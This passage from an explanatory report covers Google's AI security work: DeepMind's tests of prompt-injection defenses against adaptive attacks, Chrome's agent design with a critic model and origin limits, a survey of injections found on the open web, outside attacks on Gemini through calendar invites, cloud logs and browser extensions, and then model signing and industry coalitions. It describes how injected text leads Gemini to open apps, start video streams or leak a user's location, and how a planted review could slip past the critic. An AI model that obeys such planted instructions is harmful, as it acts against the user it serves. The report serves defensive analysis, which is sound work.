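Google DeepMind used these methods to test six defenses that don't require retraining Gemini. Three change the prompt. The developer can show the model examples of attacks (in-context learning), mark outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request (spotlighting), or reword the outside text to try to break the attack (paraphrasing). The other three check the model's input or output. A classifier checks for injections, a perplexity filter flags improbable strings of words, and in self-reflection the model reviews its own answer.

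Several of these defenses did well against fixed attacks, which were written without the defense in mind. The testers then switched to adaptive attacks, optimized against each defense. Spotlighting and self-reflection, two of the more successful defenses, became much less effective. Google DeepMind concludes that testing only with fixed attacks gives "a false sense of security".

Maria's email shows why. Suppose a company tests a new filter on a thousand old injections and blocks 990. An attacker needs only one email that works, and can keep rewriting it against a copy of the filter until it gets through. The 99% would be accurate for the old injections but a poor guide to how well the filter stops new ones.

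To harden Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind used its automated system to generate effective injections, then trained the model to ignore them and answer the user's original request. It reports that this significantly lowered the attack success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks, and calls Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family up to then. Its public summary doesn't include figures for either effect. The training also used the same general kind of attack as the tests, so an attacker with a different method might succeed more often than the test attacks did.

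Those results concern Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resisted every attack in the other benchmarks PromptArmor knew of. That is a good result for Google, though it would also be expected if those benchmarks used older, fixed attacks. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in having the hardest test.

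### Agents in Chrome

A browser agent faces a larger problem than an email assistant, because it may read any page on the web while the user is logged in to a bank or an employer's website. The injection can be in the page's own text, an advertisement or a customer's review. In December, Parker (2025) set out Google's design for such an agent in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

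A Gemini model plans the task and reads web pages, so Parker treats it as "inherently vulnerable" to injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's goal. If someone wants to buy a T-shirt and the planner tries to open their email, the critic should veto the action. The planner then gets feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

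The critic sees only a description of the proposed action, never the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. This separation is the strongest part of the design, but it also gives the critic less information. If a planted review steered the agent toward a dishonest seller's T-shirt, the proposed action would still fit the user's request, and the critic could reasonably approve it.

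The other main control limits the websites an agent may use. Browsers normally prevent a page from one *origin* (roughly, one website) from reading data from another. But an agent has to work across sites, for instance to read a recipe on one and add the ingredients to a shopping cart on another. If it were hijacked, it could carry data between sites that the browser would normally keep separate.

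Google addresses this with Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function that has no access to untrusted pages selects the relevant origins. The agent could only read the recipe site, but it could read, click and type on the grocery site. The user's bank would be on neither list. A fixed rule also limits the web addresses the model generates to known public ones, because an attacker could otherwise hide private data in an address.

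The first version tracked only the origins on which the agent could both read and act, without the separate read-only list. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. Even the full design would not stop an attack planted on a site that the task requires, such as a review containing malicious instructions on the grocery site, because that site would still be on the list.

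Chrome asks the user to confirm important steps by its AI agent. It asks before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking or medical ones, and before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model can't see. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause", so it may not always stop. A classifier also checks every page for injections while the planner works, although Parker admits that it can't catch everything.

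Google tests the whole system with automated attacks from isolated malicious websites that it builds. It prioritizes attacks that could reach many people through social media posts or advertisements, and those that could do lasting harm, such as by making a payment or stealing a password. Engineers use the attack success rate to judge each change, but Parker does not publish the rate. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking the security boundaries.

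Browser agents were still vulnerable to attack in 2026. Forkast reports that the security company Zenity compromised five of them, including Gemini, and that the user only had to visit a page with hidden instructions. Zenity's scenarios included taking over the victim's accounts, which involves the kind of movement between sites that Agent Origin Sets are meant to prevent.

### What Google found on the open web

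A demonstration can show that an attack is possible without showing that criminals use it. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for real prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages each month.

The search had three steps. A program first looked for familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were false alarms, because research papers and security blogs quote injections to explain them. Gemini then judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it was related to the page's subject. Finally, people reviewed the results.

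Most of what remained was not an attempt to rob anyone. Google sorted the injections into six categories:

- pranks, such as invisible text telling AI assistants to change their tone
- guidance from website owners who wanted AI summaries to include useful context
- search engine optimization, in which businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finished loading
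- attempts to steal data
- attempts to destroy data, such as an order to delete all the files on the user's computer

Google counted the last two as malicious. It found only a few attempts at theft, and one of its examples was a website owner's experiment. It thought the order to delete files was unlikely to work. Attackers did not seem to be widely using the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

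Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. The prediction is plausible, since agents can now do more for whoever controls them, but the 32% figure is weak evidence for it. Google gives no absolute numbers, and an increase from 25 cases to 33 would also be a 32% rise. The period also covers only three months, and some of the new cases may be further experiments.

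The search also had large gaps. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that forbid crawling, which excludes most social media. The first step could find only phrases the team already knew, so it would have missed carefully worded injections, which are the most likely to come from a capable attacker. A web archive also doesn't include people's email, calendars or shared documents. The low sophistication of injections found on public web pages is therefore weak evidence about attacks on Gemini in Workspace.

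### What outsiders found

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant, using meeting invitations, emails and shared documents. These channels are private, so a web archive can't cover them. The attacker sends an invitation with hidden instructions. The instructions have no effect until the victim asks Gemini about the day's events, and Gemini reads the instructions along with the rest of the calendar.

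Some of the consequences were much more serious than a false summary. The researchers got Gemini to switch on appliances in the victim's home, start a Zoom video stream and reveal the victim's location through a web browser. The attacker used Gemini's permission to open other applications, so the attack didn't require a flaw in Zoom or the browser.

The researchers adapted a risk-assessment method from the car industry and rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high or critical risks to Gemini's users. This figure does not mean that 73% of attacks succeed or that most users are in danger. But the attacks worked on products that people were using, which is evidence against the view that working AI products face little risk.

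The researchers told Google about these attacks, and Google deployed specific defenses against them. In June 2025, two months before the paper appeared, Google thanked all three researchers by name in its account of Gemini's layered defenses. Nassi and colleagues then reassessed the risks and judged that such defenses could reduce them to between very low and medium. That would be a substantial improvement, and the researchers had no reason to flatter Google, but their judgment covers only known attacks.

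Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes less obvious ways to inject prompts into Gemini. An attacker could plant instructions in the logs of a company's cloud service, which Gemini Cloud Assist would read when an employee asked for a summary. A malicious website could also add a search to the victim's history, which Gemini used to personalize its answers. A defense that covered only messages and documents would have missed both attacks.

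BragJack, which the security company Forever Security disclosed in September 2026, affected AI assistants in five browser products, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). Each assistant has a part inside the browser that can do things such as open files and that accepts commands only from a trusted page belonging to the vendor. A malicious browser extension could put its own code into that page and send commands itself, without having to persuade the model.

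The victim had to have the extension installed already, and the researchers reported no real-world attacks. In Chrome, the extension could read local files, take screenshots, and turn on the camera and microphone. It could not control Chrome's AI agent, though it could control the agents in the other four products. The attack bypassed the model, so content classifiers and model hardening would not have stopped it, and the fix was an ordinary software patch.

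According to SecurityWeek, Google had fixed the Chrome flaw months earlier, in early January 2026, after Palo Alto Networks reported it in October 2025. The flaw was rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and Google paid $7,000 for the report.

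## What other organizations adopted from Google's AI security work

Google has said that it wants other companies to copy its security practices. The best evidence that they have is code or text that another organization adopted from Google. A citation of Google's work is weaker evidence, because it may be only a courtesy. A similar practice elsewhere is weaker still, because companies facing the same attacks can develop the same defense independently. By these standards, Google has had the most influence on model signing, where NVIDIA uses a format that Google helped write. In red teaming and bug bounties, Google was one of several companies doing much the same thing at about the same time.

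### From a blog post to a signing standard

A company that downloads a free model cannot easily tell whether someone has altered it, because inspecting the weights does not reliably reveal hidden behavior. In October 2023 Google argued on the Security Blog that software developers had already solved much of this problem. Training a model resembles building a program, since it turns data and code into a finished file, so the tools that protect programs could also protect models. Google proposed using Sigstore, which signs files so that users can detect tampering, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for recording how someone made a file and what went into it.

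SLSA began at Google, but Sigstore had several creators, including the academic Santiago Torres-Arias. He had earlier published in-toto, a system of signed statements about how software was made (Nesbitt 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). Google applied these tools to models and helped lead the work.

The first stable version of the signing library came out in April 2025 under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) name project leaders from Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. That June, the group published the signing format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) also thank contributors at Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

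Suppose the retailer with the email assistant decides to run an open model on its own servers. Signing would work as follows:

1. The developer's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of every file in the model, including the weights and the configuration files. Changing a single character in a file changes its hash.
2. The software puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. With Sigstore, the developer logs in with an existing account and gets a certificate that soon expires, so there is no long-lived secret key to protect.
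3. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Developers can search the log for signatures that someone else made in their name.
4. After downloading the model, the retailer tells its software whose signature to expect. The software checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the signed list.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM model. The first check succeeded, but the second failed after the tester deleted one configuration file. Developers can also sign with their own key or certificate, but then nothing goes into the public log.

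The importance of naming the expected signer is easy to overlook. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers altered an open model to give a false answer about the moon landing, then uploaded it under a name one letter away from the real developer's. Google correctly says signatures would make such attacks detectable, but the impostor could validly sign the altered model with their own account. The retailer would discover the fraud only by checking who had signed.

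### Why a signed model can still be dangerous

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since a particular party signed them, but not that they were safe when signed. In the red team's "Serendipity" example, the developer would train the grading model on the poisoned essays and sign it in good faith, and the signature check would succeed for every school that downloaded it. Google says the guarantee holds "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

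SLSA was meant to cover some of this. A signed record of the training run could name the dataset, so if someone discovered the poisoned essays, the schools could find out which models were trained on them. This half of Google's proposal has progressed more slowly. Google's 2023 tools offered only experimental SLSA support for smaller models. Almost two years later, CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) still described signed records of a model's origins as a future feature of the library.

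*Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025) explains some of the difficulty. Training is long and expensive, and developers often improvise steps that no central configuration records. They must also decide whether to record only a dataset's name or every item in it. In the essay case, the name would be of limited use because the poisoned and clean datasets could share it.

Signatures are also only as trustworthy as the accounts behind them. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out that when a registry signs whatever its users upload, a software release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. The security company Chainguard, in *No, not RSA-2048*, describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access, which defeated the purpose of certificates that expire quickly.

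Finally, developers may sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and metadata that accompany a model, which developers often change or add after signing the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would stop the attack. OMS allows this, but the paper reports that open model hubs rarely do it.

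### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, a month before the library's stable release. The catalog marks these models with a "Signed" badge, which was one of Google's 2023 requests to model hubs.

NVIDIA has not followed all of Google's advice. Google recommends Sigstore as the default method, but NVIDIA instructs users to check signatures against the company's own certificate. NVIDIA also signs each model just before publication, whereas CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. NVIDIA's signature therefore protects customers from tampering after release but does little to prevent tampering inside NVIDIA.

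Kaggle, a site where data scientists share models and datasets, is the other hub often mentioned. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which authors uploaded their models as usual and Kaggle signed them in the background under each author's identity. It calls this an experiment and a prototype, but also says the partners "integrated" the standard into Kaggle. HiddenLayer writes that Kaggle is "actively adopting" it. A cautious reading is that Kaggle has tested signing but not yet made it routine. Because Google owns Kaggle, even a full rollout there would be poor evidence that Google influenced other organizations.

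Google had also wanted the common toolkits for building models to sign models automatically when saving them and verify them when loading them, but this was still a plan in April 2025. Google's remaining goal was to make signing work for very large models. The library was designed with that in mind, but *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that signing and checking at every stage is still too slow on ordinary processors to be practical in production. The largest models exceed a terabyte, and they have to be hashed and signed again after every change.

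Checking model signatures lags behind signing models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, calls adoption of signing by model producers "real" but finds that verification on download remains manual. For example, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software for running models compares checksums automatically, which catches damaged files, but customers who want to verify the signature must do so separately, and many probably don't.

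### CoSAI and the donated risk map

Google took SAIF to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which launched on July 18, 2024, under the standards body OASIS Open. Google had spent the previous year assembling the coalition, according to Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. CoSAI's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI* (2024) lists Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as the main sponsors, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz. A year later, CoSAI had more than 45 partner organizations, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025). Meta joined in February 2026.

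In September 2025 OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced that CoSAI had received the data behind SAIF's risk map. CoSAI now publishes it as the CoSAI Risk Map and has promised to keep it up to date. But Google helped found CoSAI, which lists employees of Google and Cisco as co-chairs of its governing board. The donation shows that competitors were willing to start from Google's categories, but not that any of them manages its own risks that way. LatticeFlow AI's coded version of SAIF is smaller but more independent evidence of adoption, because an outside firm chose to do the work.

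Companies other than Google also contribute to CoSAI. Two of the five editors of its signing paper worked at Google, two at Thomson Reuters and one at NVIDIA. Google and Cisco have both donated work to CoSAI. According to CoSAI's *News & Blogs*, Cisco gave it Project CodeGuard, which deals with the security of AI-generated code, in February 2026.

CoSAI (2026) lists six papers from its second year:

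- model signing (September 2025)
- responding to AI incidents (October 2025)
- the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data (January 2026)
- the future of agent security (March 2026)
- agents' identities and access rights (April 2026)
- the division of responsibility when AI goes wrong (May 2026)

It described three more as coming soon, including a second version of the protocol guidance. The AI Alliance, another industry group, called the first version the most comprehensive analysis of the protocol's threats to date. The Alliance has a seat on CoSAI's technical steering committee, so its praise is not fully independent. The signing paper carries a notice that it is not on OASIS's standards track, so companies can choose whether to follow it.

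CoSAI also has a competitor in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched in July 2026 to build open-source security tools for AI. NVIDIA started the alliance despite being a main sponsor of CoSAI and the most visible user of the signing standard. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that nearly 40 companies joined at the start, including Microsoft and Cisco but not Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. The alliance had over 120 members within about a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

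### Did Google set the norms?

Several practices in SAIF predate it. Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 and described it publicly in August 2023, a few weeks after Google described its own. In 2020, MITRE, with Microsoft and other companies, published a catalog of attacks on machine learning, which became ATLAS. Fabian and Crisp acknowledge ATLAS in Google's red team report, so in this case the documented influence is MITRE's on Google. MITRE also worked on a database of risks in open models, which Help Net Security describes in *MITRE partners with Robust Intelligence to tackle AI supply chain risks*. The database addresses the same concern as model signing, but it provides information about a model's weaknesses instead of proving its origin.

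The US standards agency NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, five months before SAIF, so the original version could not have cited Google's framework. Google tells companies that SAIF can help them meet "forthcoming standards" such as NIST's, although the NIST framework was already out. Google (2024) presented SAIF's six elements and its signing proposal in slides that NIST hosts, but this is not evidence that NIST adopted either.

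The timing makes Google's influence more plausible in two other cases. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common web flaws, published its first top ten for language models in August 2023, with prompt injection ranked first. Its volunteers had started work in May, though, before SAIF appeared. The British and American cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidelines for secure AI development that November. Google and Google DeepMind contributed to them, but so did Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and the British agency had published its own principles for machine learning in 2022. Google's cloud staff later mapped SAIF onto the British guidelines, which shows that the two are compatible but not that the agencies took anything from SAIF.

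Bug bounties have a clearer common cause. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House, one of which was to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses in AI systems. Richardson and Hansen cited that commitment as background to Google's AI bounty, along with a public event that August at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people tested language models from several companies. Microsoft opened a bounty for the AI features in its Bing search engine on October 12, 2023, two weeks before Google announced its own. Because both companies had already made the same commitment, neither needed to copy the other.

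Under the commitment, companies could either set up bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses such as unsafe behavior, or add AI systems to their existing bug bounties. Google added AI systems to its existing bug bounties, which allowed it to keep its promise without paying for jailbreaks.
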